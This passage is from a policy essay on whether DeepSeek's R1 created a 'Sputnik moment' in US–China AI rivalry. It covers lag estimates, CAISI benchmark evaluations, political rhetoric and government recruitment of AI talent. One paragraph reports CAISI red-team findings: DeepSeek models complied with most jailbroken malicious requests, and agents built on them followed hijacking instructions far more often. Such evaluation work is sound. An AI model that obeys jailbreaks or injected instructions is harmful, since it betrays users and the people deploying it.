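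Yet DeepSeek had published V3, along with the $5.6 million figure, a month earlier. S&P Global describes the market's response to V3 as delayed, with investors grasping how efficient it was only after R1 came out and the app became popular. Patel and colleagues, who had been writing about DeepSeek for months, complained that only the hype about the company was new. Because people may hear news weeks after it becomes available, any comparison of urgency with China's estimated lag has to account for when they heard it.

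### An advertisement six days early

On Tuesday 21 January Alexandr Wang of Scale AI took out a full page in The Washington Post with the message "Dear President Trump, America must win the AI war." A longer letter, Scale AI's *Win the AI War*, asked for five things:

- more federal spending on AI, with a larger share for computing power and data
- a task force on the workforce
- federal agencies ready to use AI by 2027
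- more energy production
- regulation sector by sector

Wang wrote that China's government spent about ten times as much as America's on putting AI to use. Scale sells data to AI developers and works for the Pentagon, so it stood to gain from the first and third proposals.

Wang's advertisement ran six days before the market fall, so the fall can't have prompted it. R1 probably didn't either, since it had come out only the day before the advertisement and Wang had already given an interview about his plan. But V3 may have played a part. Wang wrote that Chinese models had been more than a year behind in 2023, that this was no longer so, and that China had made very powerful advances "in the past month alone". He named no model, but V3 fits the date. If he meant V3, he responded to the evidence before investors did, as we would expect if his sense of urgency depended on how far behind China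 was.

Wang himself, however, said he acted because the new administration wanted advice from the industry. "They're listening," he said, as reported in *Scale AI CEO to Trump* (Albergotti, 2025). He had been warning about China for years, and a new president would have been a good occasion for the letter whether or not DeepSeek had released anything. The advertisement does show that the language of war was in use before the panic. Trump had also announced Stargate, a privately funded $500 billion plan for AI infrastructure, days before the market fell (Meyer, 2025). DeepSeek gave a striking example to people who already wanted an American mobilisation, much as Sputnik had done for the school reformers of 1957.

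### Amodei's case for tighter controls

Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave the fullest response of any laboratory head. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei argued that DeepSeek had done roughly what anyone should have expected, and that export controls now mattered even more. NBC DFW dates the essay to 29 January, two days after Nvidia's shares fell.

He began with three regularities. First, models improve fairly smoothly as companies spend more on training. Second, new ideas and better chips keep lowering the cost of any given level of ability, by a factor of about four a year in his estimate. Companies spend the savings on more training because a smarter model is worth so much. Third, a new kind of training occasionally appears, as reinforcement learning for reasoning did in 2024. At first, a small amount of spending on it brings a large improvement, so several companies can catch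 up with the leader for a while.

Amodei then applied this trend to V3. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months earlier for "a few $10M's", not billions. If costs fell fourfold per year, an equally good model should by then cost three or four times less. V3 was somewhat worse, by a margin worth about another factor of two in cost, so a cost eight times lower would be normal. V3's $5.6 million would be exactly on trend if Sonnet had cost about $45 million. Amodei wouldn't give Sonnet's exact cost, but he judged V3 "on-trend at best". He concluded that V3 came close to American models 7 to 10 months older and cost a good deal less. He found R1 less interesting as engineering, since it added to V3 a method that OpenAI had already shown to work. For him, the new development was that a Chinese company had been the first to show the expected fall in cost.

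The argument depends heavily on the factor of four, which Amodei presents as a guess. His team's 2020 estimate was a factor of 1.68 a year, for algorithms alone. With that number, the normal saving would be only a little over threefold, and V3 would be ahead of the trend if Sonnet had cost more than about $19 million. Patel and colleagues also cite estimates of four, so his guess was not unusual, but outsiders could not check the calculation without knowing what Sonnet cost. In a LessWrong forum discussion headed *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a reader asked whether Amodei had deliberately played down R1-Zero. The team behind the ARC Prize, a contest in AI reasoning, considered R1-Zero significantly more important than R1.

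Amodei thought V3 was on trend, but he argued that the controls mattered more than before. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027, and to need millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars. American companies would have the chips. If China got them too, both countries would have such AI, and China might pull ahead by putting more of its talent and money into military uses. If China didn't get them, only America and its allies would have such AI, and they might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one, since AI can help to build better AI. Controls could not stop a company from getting a few tens of thousands of chips, but $100 billion of trade is much harder to hide than $1 billion. So DeepSeek's success with tens of thousands of chips did not show that China could get millions.

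A critic could dispute the premise that powerful AI needs millions of chips, or the inference that a temporary lead could become a lasting one, which Amodei himself called only a possibility. He also had a commercial interest in controls on Chinese competitors. Most important here, his argument depends little on the current lag. He put the lag at 7 to 10 months and thought DeepSeek's progress was normal, yet he called the controls "even more existentially important than they were a week ago". By his account, the gap had not suddenly closed that week, but people were now citing DeepSeek as a reason to drop the controls, and he wrote the essay to answer them.

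### Parity and failed controls

Commentary in late January concluded that China had caught up, that frontier models were cheap to train, and that export controls had failed. The Diplomat's *China's DeepSeek Is America's AI Sputnik Moment* made all three claims. It held that a Chinese model was now as good as the leading American ones, after years in which people thought America was two or three years ahead. DeepSeek reported V3's training cost honestly, but people compared the cost of that one training run with the entire budgets of American companies. Sonnet cost tens of millions of dollars to train, which was several times as much as V3 rather than hundreds of times as much. DeepSeek charged $2.20 per million output tokens for R1, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1. Epoch AI attributed most of that difference to OpenAI's large profit margin.

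Parity is harder to judge, because the lag differs between V3 and R1. On maths and programming, R1 matched o1-1217, the 17 December version of one of the best public models. It did so about a month after that version's date and four months after OpenAI first announced o1. Epoch AI estimated that V3, the model underlying R1, lagged by about six months, close to Amodei's range. OpenAI had also shown results for o3, an unreleased model much stronger than either R1 or o1. A month before R1, Google had released a reasoning model that was cheaper and beat R1 on the three benchmarks Google reported. Patel and colleagues agreed with Amodei that reasoning models were unusually easy to copy at this stage, and they expected the gap to widen again.

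Distillation might be another reason to doubt parity, since a company that depends on a stronger model's outputs can follow that model closely but will find it hard to overtake. Patel and colleagues believed that some of DeepSeek's data came from OpenAI's models. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek later denied that R1's success had depended on rivals' outputs, in documents accompanying the peer-reviewed version of its paper. It conceded that the web pages it had collected for V3 included many answers written by OpenAI's models.

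The Diplomat argued that the export controls no longer tightly constrained China's progress. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) went further and suggested that they might be speeding it up, by forcing Chinese engineers to use their chips more efficiently. V3's design offers some support for this. The H800 exchanges data with neighbouring chips at less than half the speed of the H100, the chip it was adapted from, and DeepSeek worked hard to reduce that traffic. But if American laboratories were making similar savings with unrestricted chips, as Amodei claimed, the controls had not given DeepSeek any special advantage.

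Neither side could prove much from the chips DeepSeek had. The H800s used to train V3 were legal to buy until October 2023, so DeepSeek's success shows that the first version of the rules had a large gap, but it shows little about the stricter version, which had been in force for just over a year. Amodei took the mixture of chips as proof that the controls were working, because he thought DeepSeek would otherwise have bought only H100s. But Patel and colleagues estimated that it had about 10,000 H100s, which the rules had banned from the start, and Amodei thought any H100s it had must have been smuggled. Nvidia said DeepSeek had complied with the rules. Rush Doshi, one of the fellows Froman consulted, thought it was too early to say that the controls should be lifted.

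CSIS's *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* objected to the comparison with Sputnik because the Soviet Union had built its satellite largely without American help, while DeepSeek relied on American chips and drew on research that both countries share. But CSIS recommended much the same response as those who accepted the comparison, warning that the next Chinese breakthrough might be a Sputnik moment if Washington did not invest more.

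### Investors, officials and researchers

Investors were the most visibly frightened, but they mainly feared losing profits. If good models needed fewer chips, Nvidia would sell less, whichever country the discovery came from. The Chinese origin probably added to the shock, since Google's cheap reasoning model had caused no similar reaction in December. Still, selling Nvidia shares because chips may be less scarce doesn't show the kind of fear that leads people to join the government. Amodei called the fall in Nvidia's share price "baffling", and Nvidia praised R1 as an "excellent AI advancement", according to *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025).

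Officials talked about national rivalry, but Trump's welcome for cheaper AI fits poorly with the idea of a Sputnik moment, since no one in 1957 expected the satellite to save Americans money. The heads of AI companies generally praised DeepSeek. Sam Altman of OpenAI called R1 an "impressive model", according to Economy Middle East's *China's DeepSeek AI should be a "wakeup call" to U.S. industries*. Aravind Srinivas of the search company Perplexity told CNBC that the Chinese were innovating as well as copying. Even Amodei wrote that he did not see DeepSeek's staff as adversaries and that they seemed like "smart, curious researchers", though he worried about the government they had to answer to.

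The best glimpse of how ordinary researchers reacted comes from Sebastian Mallaby, an economics fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, who had dinner with a group of machine learning scientists on the evening of the market fall. Most of them were from universities or start-ups. He told Froman that DeepSeek's model had excited them, and none of the reasons he gave concerned losing to China. The academics had plenty of ideas but no money to test them, and they hoped that cheaper training would put them "back in the game". They also liked that DeepSeek had trained its model on reasoning problems generated by a model, which might ease a shortage of good training material.

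This is someone else's description of one table of guests, who may have been delighted by the paper and still worried about what it meant for their country. The guests also resemble the mostly academic researchers who, six months earlier, had hardly mentioned geopolitics when University College London asked what worried them about AI. The guests' excitement fits the fixed pattern, but nobody had recorded how they felt about China before R1. Few of the guests, if any, worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, whose staff had more reason to see DeepSeek as a rival.

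## February to December 2025: the lag is measured and the rhetoric continues

Some analysts rejected the Sputnik comparison even during the panic. In late January, Huw Roberts, an associate fellow at the British defence think tank RUSI, argued that DeepSeek's release was not a turning point. His commentary, *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, defined a real Sputnik moment as one in which China overtook the United States, and R1 had not put China ahead. Western companies already knew many of DeepSeek's techniques, and they could learn the rest from its open models and apply them with far more computing power. Roberts thought China was unlikely to take the lead in advanced AI in the medium term, and could not compete on equal terms without breakthroughs in making its own chips.

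This forecast assumed that progress would keep coming from ever more computing power. Roberts noted that Chinese scientists were also exploring other routes, such as brain-inspired AI, and that one of these might produce a genuine shock. He also thought China might pull ahead by using cheap models across its economy, which Americans would notice only slowly. A measure of the lag between each country's best models would not show that kind of lead.

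### CAISI's two evaluations

The US government published its own measurements on 30 September. CAISI, part of the federal standards agency NIST, compared three DeepSeek models (R1, a version of R1 updated in May, and V3.1 from August) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, some of them private. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model beat V3.1, the strongest DeepSeek model tested, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the American model solved over 20 percent more tasks.

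In November CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot had released on the 6th. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, published on 12 December, describes it as the most capable Chinese model at its release but still behind the leading American ones. It also gives scores for the models CAISI evaluated in September. The figures below are the percentage of tasks each model solved.

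| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | K2 Thinking | V3.1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | Cybersecurity | 65.6 | 66.7 | 50.5 | 36.7 | 26.7 |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity | 73.5 | 46.9 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 16.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software engineering | 63.0 | 66.7 | 56.2 | 54.8 | 25.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge | 89.8 | 90.2 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 87.5 |
| MMMLU | Knowledge in many languages | 87.7 | 83.8 | 83.2 | 82.2 | 82.7 |
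| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 86.9 | 78.8 | 83.8 | 79.3 | 72.6 |
| SMT 2025 | Competition maths | 91.8 | 82.2 | 93.1 | 86.2 | 75.0 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Competition maths | 91.9 | 66.7 | 84.3 | 77.6 | 58.3 |

How far behind China looks depends on the benchmark. V3.1 was about one point short of the best American score on MMLU-Pro, but on Cybench it solved little more than half as many tasks as GPT-5. It beat Opus 4, an American flagship from May, on science and both maths tests. K2 Thinking beat GPT-5 on one of the maths tests. CAISI called K2 Thinking only a modest improvement on V3.1, especially in cybersecurity and maths. That is fair for Cybench, where K2 Thinking gained nothing, but on CVE-Bench it scored almost 14 points higher than V3.1, which was less than three months older.

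CAISI also contradicted January's talk of cheap Chinese AI. It found that GPT-5 mini cost 35 percent less on average than the best DeepSeek model for the same results, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). That figure covers the cost of using the models, so it has no bearing on whether DeepSeek trained V3 for $5.6 million.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, summed up the September evaluation by saying that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". His description fits the cybersecurity scores much better than the general knowledge scores. Lutnick's department oversees CAISI and promotes American technology, so he had reason to choose the more flattering description. The ranking itself looks sound, because Epoch AI also puts American models first.

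The September announcement contained both evidence that China trailed and a new reason to worry, which was that people around the world were adopting insecure Chinese models. DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests made with a common jailbreaking technique, which tricks a model into ignoring its safety training, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents built on it were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from their task. Downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000 percent since January. Lutnick concluded that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted", and Axios wrote of an alarm in its headline.

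### Does January stand out?

Epoch AI's comparison, the source of the seven-month average lag, covers a longer period and more companies. Every frontier model in it since 2023 is American. For each day, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese score so far on its capability index and counts the time since an American model first beat that score. Scores within one point count as equal. The lag peaked at 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

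Epoch AI doesn't say when the four-month minimum occurred, but we can roughly reconstruct the lag during 2025 from its scores. The lags below start from the release of the most recent leading American model that the best Chinese model had matched.

| Date in 2025 | Event | Best Chinese model so far (score) | American model it matched | Lag, months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January | DeepSeek releases R1 | R1 (139.3) | o1-mini, September 2024 | 4 |
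| 13 March | OpenAI writes to the White House | R1 (139.3) | o1-mini, September 2024 | 6 |
| 8 May | Senate hearing | Qwen3, April version (139.4) | o1-mini, September 2024 | 8 |
| 23 July | AI Action Plan | R1, May version (141.8) | o1, December 2024 | 7 |
| 25 July | Alibaba releases Qwen3 Thinking | Qwen3 Thinking (145.3) | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 4 |
| 30 September | CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation | Qwen3-Max (145.3) | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 6 |
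| 12 December | CAISI's Kimi evaluation | Qwen3-Max (145.3) | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 9 |

The lag reached a low point in January, but Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking brought it back to about four months in July, and no comparable panic followed. January differed mainly in how many people noticed. The lag had been falling since May 2024, when it was 14 months, so anyone who had last paid attention then had good reason to be startled by R1. R1 may not account for the whole fall, though. Epoch AI lists the December and March versions of V3 with a single score, close to o1-mini's, so it is unclear how much V3 had already narrowed the lag.

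These lags could easily be wrong by a month or more. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for Qwen3 Thinking runs from 141.9 to 148.4, which includes the score of OpenAI's o3, 146.8. If the two models were really equal, the July lag was three months. The widening after July is clearer, because the best Chinese scores hardly moved between then and December, and no Chinese model passed o3, while the American record rose to 150.0 with GPT-5 in August and 154.0 with Gemini 3 Pro in November.

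Judging by Epoch AI's scale, CAISI's September evaluation also appears to have left out China's best model. DeepSeek's V3.1 scored 138.5, almost seven points below the model that Alibaba had released a month earlier. CAISI had set out to test DeepSeek, but its results could no longer be taken as a measure of China's position. The November test of K2 Thinking came closer to measuring that position, since Epoch AI scores that model about level with Alibaba's best.

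Nobody could have consulted this series during the year, because its data run to mid-December. Other estimates at the time made China look closer. In October, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models, which include nearly all the leading Chinese ones, lagged by three months on average. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, cites a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese systems from nine percent to two percent in 13 months. An attentive researcher could have ended the year believing either that China was far behind or that it was almost level.

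### What company heads told Washington

In its 13 March proposals for the new administration's AI Action Plan, OpenAI (2025) conceded that R1's reasoning was "at best on par with several US models", but took R1 as evidence that America's lead "is not wide and is narrowing". Whether the lead was narrowing depends on the starting date. By Epoch AI's later scores, the lag was much smaller than in the spring of 2024, but it had grown by about two months since R1's release.

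The document listed four strategic advantages for China. Two were an authoritarian government's ability to marshal resources quickly and the Belt and Road programme of foreign infrastructure projects, through which China could spread its AI. The other two were regulation by individual American states and copyright rules in democratic countries. OpenAI asked for changes to both, including relief from the 781 AI bills it counted in state legislatures that year and protection for training on copyrighted material. It also called DeepSeek "state-controlled", although Goodrich had found no strong connection between the company and the Chinese government. OpenAI may have been sincere in all of this, but it also had its own interest in changing the state and copyright laws.

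On 8 May, Sam Altman gave two impressions of America's lead over China at a Senate hearing titled "Winning the AI Race". He opened by saying how proud OpenAI was that America was "leading in AI so significantly", according to the transcript published by Lima-Strong (2025) in *Transcript*. When Senator Ted Cruz later asked how close China was, Altman replied that it was very hard to say, but that America was ahead by "not a huge amount of time", as quoted in Fox Business' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman*. Epoch AI's scores give a lag of about eight months for that day. A speaker could honestly call that lag either significant or short, and could keep using such loose phrases even if it doubled or halved.

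Altman said staying ahead was not "rocket science" and that American companies needed only to keep doing what had worked and avoid a silly mistake. This was the most relaxed statement about the race from any witness quoted here, though he did not present it as a change of mind. Su was more anxious, telling senators that American leadership was "absolutely not guaranteed" and that the country had to run faster. Smith thought the winner would be the country whose technology the rest of the world adopted most widely. By that standard, China could still win with a model nine months behind if the model was free and good enough, so a growing lag would give Smith little reason to relax.

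The witnesses' requests were much like those in OpenAI's March document. Altman said making developers vet their systems before release would be "disastrous", and several of the executives asked for faster construction of power plants and data centres. In October, four weeks after CAISI's first evaluation, OpenAI (2025) wrote to the White House science office again. It welcomed the administration's view that "maintaining the country's lead in AI" depended on chips, data, talent and energy, and its case for building more did not require China to be catching up.

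### What politicians said

At the May hearing, two senators who disagreed about regulation both used the race narrative to support their positions. Cruz opened by saying that America had to beat China and should do so through light regulation. He said afterwards that losing would be "catastrophic", according to Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the committee, also wanted to win, but through federal technical standards and closer work with allies. She feared a repeat of Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company whose equipment Western governments had to remove from their networks after it had spread.

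That month the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. According to Abiri, supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose the AI arms race to China. The moratorium did not become law.

The administration published its AI Action Plan on 23 July. In the opening lines, as quoted by Asia Times, it declares a race for "global dominance" and calls victory imperative, "just like we won the space race". The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, a summary of the plan, states that America already leads the world in data-centre construction, computing hardware and models. The administration could hold both views because it wanted to turn its current lead into a lasting alliance built on American technology. But if being ahead and falling behind are both reasons to hurry, no estimate of the lag could justify slowing down.

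The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), archived in AGORA's collection of AI laws and policies, also directs agencies to gather intelligence on foreign frontier projects and CAISI to study whether Chinese models follow Communist Party talking points. NIST presents the September evaluation as a response to the plan. The officials who announced the race commissioned the first government measurement of it, and they cited the favourable result as a reason to keep going.

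Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, argues that the race narrative persists because it suits companies that want freedom from oversight and politicians who want a simple story. He also uses the shrinking gap to argue against racing. If rivals copy every advance within months, a country that abandons safety rules for speed gives up something permanent for a lead that soon disappears. That argument fails if the first country to build AGI can keep everyone else from catching up, and benchmark scores can't show whether it could.

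Abiri's explanation fits the unchanging rhetoric well, but it is hard to test because a politician who sincerely feared China would have said many of the same things. Stronger evidence is that people used the fear of China to argue for such different policies. Cruz's light regulation, Cantwell's standards and OpenAI's copyright request can't all have followed from an estimate of how many months China trailed.

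### The public

RAND surveyed 2,000 Americans in the spring of 2025 through its American Life Panel and weighted the answers to represent the population. Respondents rated from 0 to 10 how important it was for the United States to lead the world in AI and how concerned they would be if China did. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 37 percent gave American leadership a 10 and 38 percent gave their concern about China a 10. On each question, 72 percent chose 6 or higher.

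After controlling for sex, age and education, RAND found that people who said they were more familiar with AI considered American leadership more important but were neither more nor less worried about Chinese leadership. RAND infers that the worry comes from people's general view of China. If so, a new benchmark result should hardly change that worry, which would be the fixed pattern. This is plausible, but familiarity with chatbots is a poor measure of whether someone knows how Chinese and American models compare.

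RAND asked only once, so the survey can't show whether the public's worry rose after R1 or faded later. Its question about China was also hypothetical, and a person could be extremely concerned about what would happen if China led while thinking that very unlikely. The answers therefore measure how bad Americans thought defeat would be. Urgency also depends on how close they thought defeat was, which neither question covered.

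### Whether urgency eased

Much of the year's rhetoric came too early to show how people respond to evidence that America is ahead. OpenAI's March proposals, the Senate hearing and the Action Plan all preceded CAISI's first evaluation, and the lag widened most clearly after July. Roberts and others had argued in January that America remained well ahead, but an analyst's argument is easier to ignore than a government test. The last three months of the year are therefore the useful period for comparison.

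Officials showed no sign of relaxing in those months. Lutnick treated DeepSeek's weakness as a further reason for vigilance, and in December CAISI reported that K2 Thinking trailed but also remarked on the "growing depth" of China's AI sector. These officials' urgency therefore didn't simply track estimates of China's position, at least over a few months. A ratchet would also require their urgency to have risen in January, which this evidence doesn't show. Politicians had been talking about an AI race for years by then, so the fixed pattern fits them about as well.

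OpenAI's statements contain slightly more evidence of a response. In its March document, the company cited R1 to argue that the lead was shrinking, whereas in its October letter it wrote of maintaining the lead. But a company can change its emphasis to suit what it is requesting, and two documents are too few to tell that apart from a change in belief. Altman's description of the lead shifted almost as much within one morning in May.

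None of these statements came from a working researcher. An engineer at OpenAI might have found Altman's testimony exaggerated, or might have worried more than he did. RAND found worry among the public, but that is weak evidence about researchers, who in 2019 had cared much less than the public about competition with China. University College London's survey of researchers' worries had closed six months before R1's release, so it can't show whether R1 frightened them or whether any fear lasted.

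## February 2025 to March 2026: did researchers enter state service?

Changing jobs is a stricter test of urgency than giving a speech, but there is no public count of how many frontier researchers (those who develop the most capable models) entered state service in the 14 months after R1's release. Only a few people are known to have done so, and most of them are executives. The government was dismissing AI specialists for part of that time, so the small number of known recruits doesn't show that researchers were unwilling to join.

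### Dismissals at the science agencies

The Biden administration had spent its last 18 months persuading AI experts to leave the private sector, in a campaign called the National AI Talent Surge. According to Lawfare, it had hired 250 by October 2024 and planned to hire more than 500 others by September 2025. Most recruits worked on practical problems, such as shortening the wait for Social Security payments, and few, if any, would have been candidates for an AGI project.

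The American Institute of Physics (AIP, 2025) reports that the National Science Foundation laid off 168 people on 18 February 2025, four weeks after R1's release. Many were experts in AI and computer science who chose which research to fund. About half got their jobs back after a court ruling, according to Axios' *Science and tech agency cuts spark industry pushback* (2025). NIST, the parent agency of CAISI, planned to dismiss 497 recent hires. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) warned that this would gut the AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, while the country was trying to stay ahead of China. NIST dismissed 73 people in that round, but many more left during the year. *Federal Science Workforce Declines Sharply Under Trump* (Zhang, 2026) found that NIST lost 17 percent of its staff in 2025, the Department of Energy 15 percent and the National Science Foundation more than 30 percent. New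 hires made up no more than 2 percent of the workforce at the science agencies.

Angelica Quirarte, who had helped run the Talent Surge, estimated that about a tenth of its recruits were still in government by April (Bennett, *Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired By Biden*). That would be around 25 people. Her figure is a guess, since she had resigned 23 days into the new administration. Another former official told Bennett that many people would now think twice about working for the government. Yet on 3 April the White House budget office told agencies to recruit people with experience of building AI systems.

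In a letter to Lutnick on 10 March, trade groups argued against the cuts, warning that shrinking NIST would damage the American AI industry's ability to lead the world. The administration also wanted the United States to lead in AI, but it evidently did not think this depended on government scientists. That position is consistent if companies do the work that matters. It also means that officials were not trying to use the shock of DeepSeek to recruit researchers in the first months after it.

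The hiring figures are hard to interpret because they depend on how many posts the government has as well as how many researchers are willing to join. Suppose DeepSeek had raised the number of willing researchers from 50 to 500, while dismissals and a hiring freeze cut the number of posts from 200 to 20. The maximum number of hires would have fallen from 50 to 20, although ten times as many researchers wanted to serve. Dated applications from researchers at the frontier companies would be much better evidence of willingness than hires.

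### Executives in uniform

The Army made the most visible appointments. On 13 June 2025 it swore in four technology leaders as part-time lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve, in a new unit called Detachment 201. The U.S. Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025) names them as Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, who was advising the start-up Thinking Machines Lab. McGrew was the closest of the four to a frontier researcher, because he had been OpenAI's chief research officer while the others ran technology or products.

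The officers gave up little to join. According to WIRED's *What Big Tech’s Band of Execs Will Do in the Army* (2025), they kept their civilian jobs, skipped basic training and had to serve about 120 hours a year, some of which they could work remotely. For the four of them together, that is about 480 hours a year, or a quarter of one full-time job.

DeepSeek can't have inspired the scheme, because Sankar and a Pentagon official, Brynt Parmeter, began planning it after they met in early 2024. That October Sankar promised to be "first in line", and he then recruited the other three. DeepSeek may still have helped to persuade them, or to speed up the Army, but they didn't mention it when they gave their reasons. Weil told WIRED that he had simply wanted to help when Sankar explained the programme, and that ten years earlier joining would probably have got him "canceled". In an essay published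 on the day of the ceremony, Sankar wrote that America had given a life to him and to his father, who grew up in a mud hut in India, and that technologists like him needed to give back. He had also spoken of an "undeclared state of emergency", which is closer to a response to a threat. All of them might have had self-interested reasons as well. Palantir held a $759 million Army contract for AI systems, and OpenAI announced a $200 million defence contract at about the time Weil took his oath, though the Army said the officers would have no say in its contracts.

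Three more executives joined a year later. The U.S. Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* (2026) quotes each of them. Dane Knecht of the internet company Cloudflare wanted to help the Army "maintain a strategic advantage". Sam Pullara, an investor, talked about solving the Army's technical problems. Serkan Piantino, who co-founded Facebook's AI research lab, said that people with the right experience had a duty to serve. None of the three named China in these remarks, although Knecht may well have had it in mind.

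### The Genesis Mission and the Tech Force

On 24 November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme that uses AI to speed up scientific research. In the order, reprinted in the Federal Register's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), he described America as in "a race for global technology dominance" and called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The Manhattan Project moved scientists to government sites, but the Genesis Mission mainly connects supercomputers, scientific data and other resources the government already owns. The order provides for fellowships, internships and apprenticeships if Congress funds them, but sets no target for hiring researchers. The department expected much of the expertise to come from partners. Power Magazine's *DOE’s ‘Genesis Mission’ Enlists AI to Double U.S. Research Productivity*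 reports that 24 organisations had agreed to collaborate by 18 December.

Some frontier researchers may have worked on government problems through such agreements, which would count as state service by contract. But a company's management decides whether to sign an agreement, so an engineer who then spends a month on fusion data hasn't shown any fear of China, or even volunteered.

The administration's main recruitment drive began in December 2025, when OPM, the federal personnel office, announced the US Tech Force and cited the president's aim of securing America's lead. The first cohort was to be 1,000 people serving for two years. *US Tech Force*, an analysis by LawAI, which had proposed a reserve corps, notes that this was ambitious, since the Talent Surge had hired about 250 people and the latest class of the U.S. Digital Corps, a similar programme, had only 70.

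Scott Kupor, the head of OPM, hoped to fill the Tech Force cohort as early as the end of March 2026, but agencies were only receiving their first lists of candidates that month, according to Federal News Network's *OPM releases first round of Tech Force candidates* (2026). By May, OPM had made 180 to 200 hires, but only 10 had started work. About 60 had started by June and about 500 by 17 November, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). In July, OPM added a "War Force" to recruit hundreds of engineers with AI and data skills for the Pentagon, according to Jamison's *OPM, DOW Launch War Force Recruiting Initiative* (2026).

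The delays came mostly from the government's own procedures. Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026) reports that personnel offices were confused about which hiring rules applied and were not used to choosing candidates from a central list. It also notes that the programme began after almost 20,000 federal technology workers left under the administration's cuts. Even November's 500 recruits therefore replaced only a small part of those who had left.

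These recruits also differed from the staff of a frontier laboratory. The Tech Force wanted software and data engineers early in their careers, and the first one to start at OPM had graduated the year before. Kupor planned to assign others to detect health insurance fraud. The pay of $150,000 to $200,000 is high for a new federal employee but only about a tenth of what OpenAI gave its average employee in stock. A young engineer might join for the salary and the experience, which the programme's partner companies promised to value afterwards. Without a survey of the 500 recruits, we can't tell how many cared about China.

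### Chinese-born researchers

A patriotic appeal to beat China leaves out many AI researchers in America. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, use a sample of 675 researchers who had papers at the 2019 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Of those working at American institutions, 31 percent had earned their first degree in the United States and 27 percent in China. Some critics of the AI race narrative go further and claim that it drives away researchers it should rally.

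Sheehan and Zhuang tested part of this claim by tracing the 100 researchers in the sample who had a first degree from China and worked in the United States in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had moved to Chinese ones and three had gone elsewhere. The long-run stay rate for Chinese researchers who come to America for a doctorate is about 90 percent. Because the group is small, the margin of error extends from roughly 79 to 92 percent, so the result is no sign of an exodus. The 87 stayed through visa delays and several failed prosecutions of Chinese scientists. In a separate 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42 percent said they felt racially profiled by the American government.

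But the few who left may matter a great deal. One of the ten, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and later founded Moonshot, which makes Kimi K2 Thinking. Two others took leading roles at large Chinese technology companies, and five became professors at top universities.

The United States seems to be doing worse at attracting new people. Between the 2019 and 2022 conferences, the share of sampled authors at American institutions fell from 59 to 42 percent, while the share at Chinese institutions rose from 11 to 28 percent. More researchers from China were staying there. It's hard to attribute this to the race narrative, since the pandemic closed borders in the same years and China's own laboratories were improving. Sheehan and Zhuang note that China offered few chances to work at the forefront of AI five or ten years ago and now offers many. A smaller lag can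 therefore draw researchers to China even if American politicians don't talk about a race.

So the strong form of the claim fails for established researchers, and the decline in arrivals has too many possible causes to settle it. These figures also can't show what happened after DeepSeek released R1. The conference samples end in 2022, and the data on the 100 researchers compare only 2019 with late 2025, so they don't distinguish scientists who left before R1 from those who left after it.

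None of the 87 researchers who stayed worked for a government agency either. Forty-one worked for companies, 40 were professors and six were finishing doctorates or in junior research posts. Their absence from government may have had nothing to do with whether they feared China, because those who were still Chinese citizens could not get security clearances, however much they wanted an American victory.

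### The terms Anthropic refused

By early 2026 a frontier laboratory could serve the state without any of its staff leaving. Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the Pentagon for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, and was the first frontier company to put its models on the government's classified networks. Its contracts had never covered mass surveillance inside the United States or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon, by then renamed the Department of War, now demanded permission for "any lawful use" of the models.

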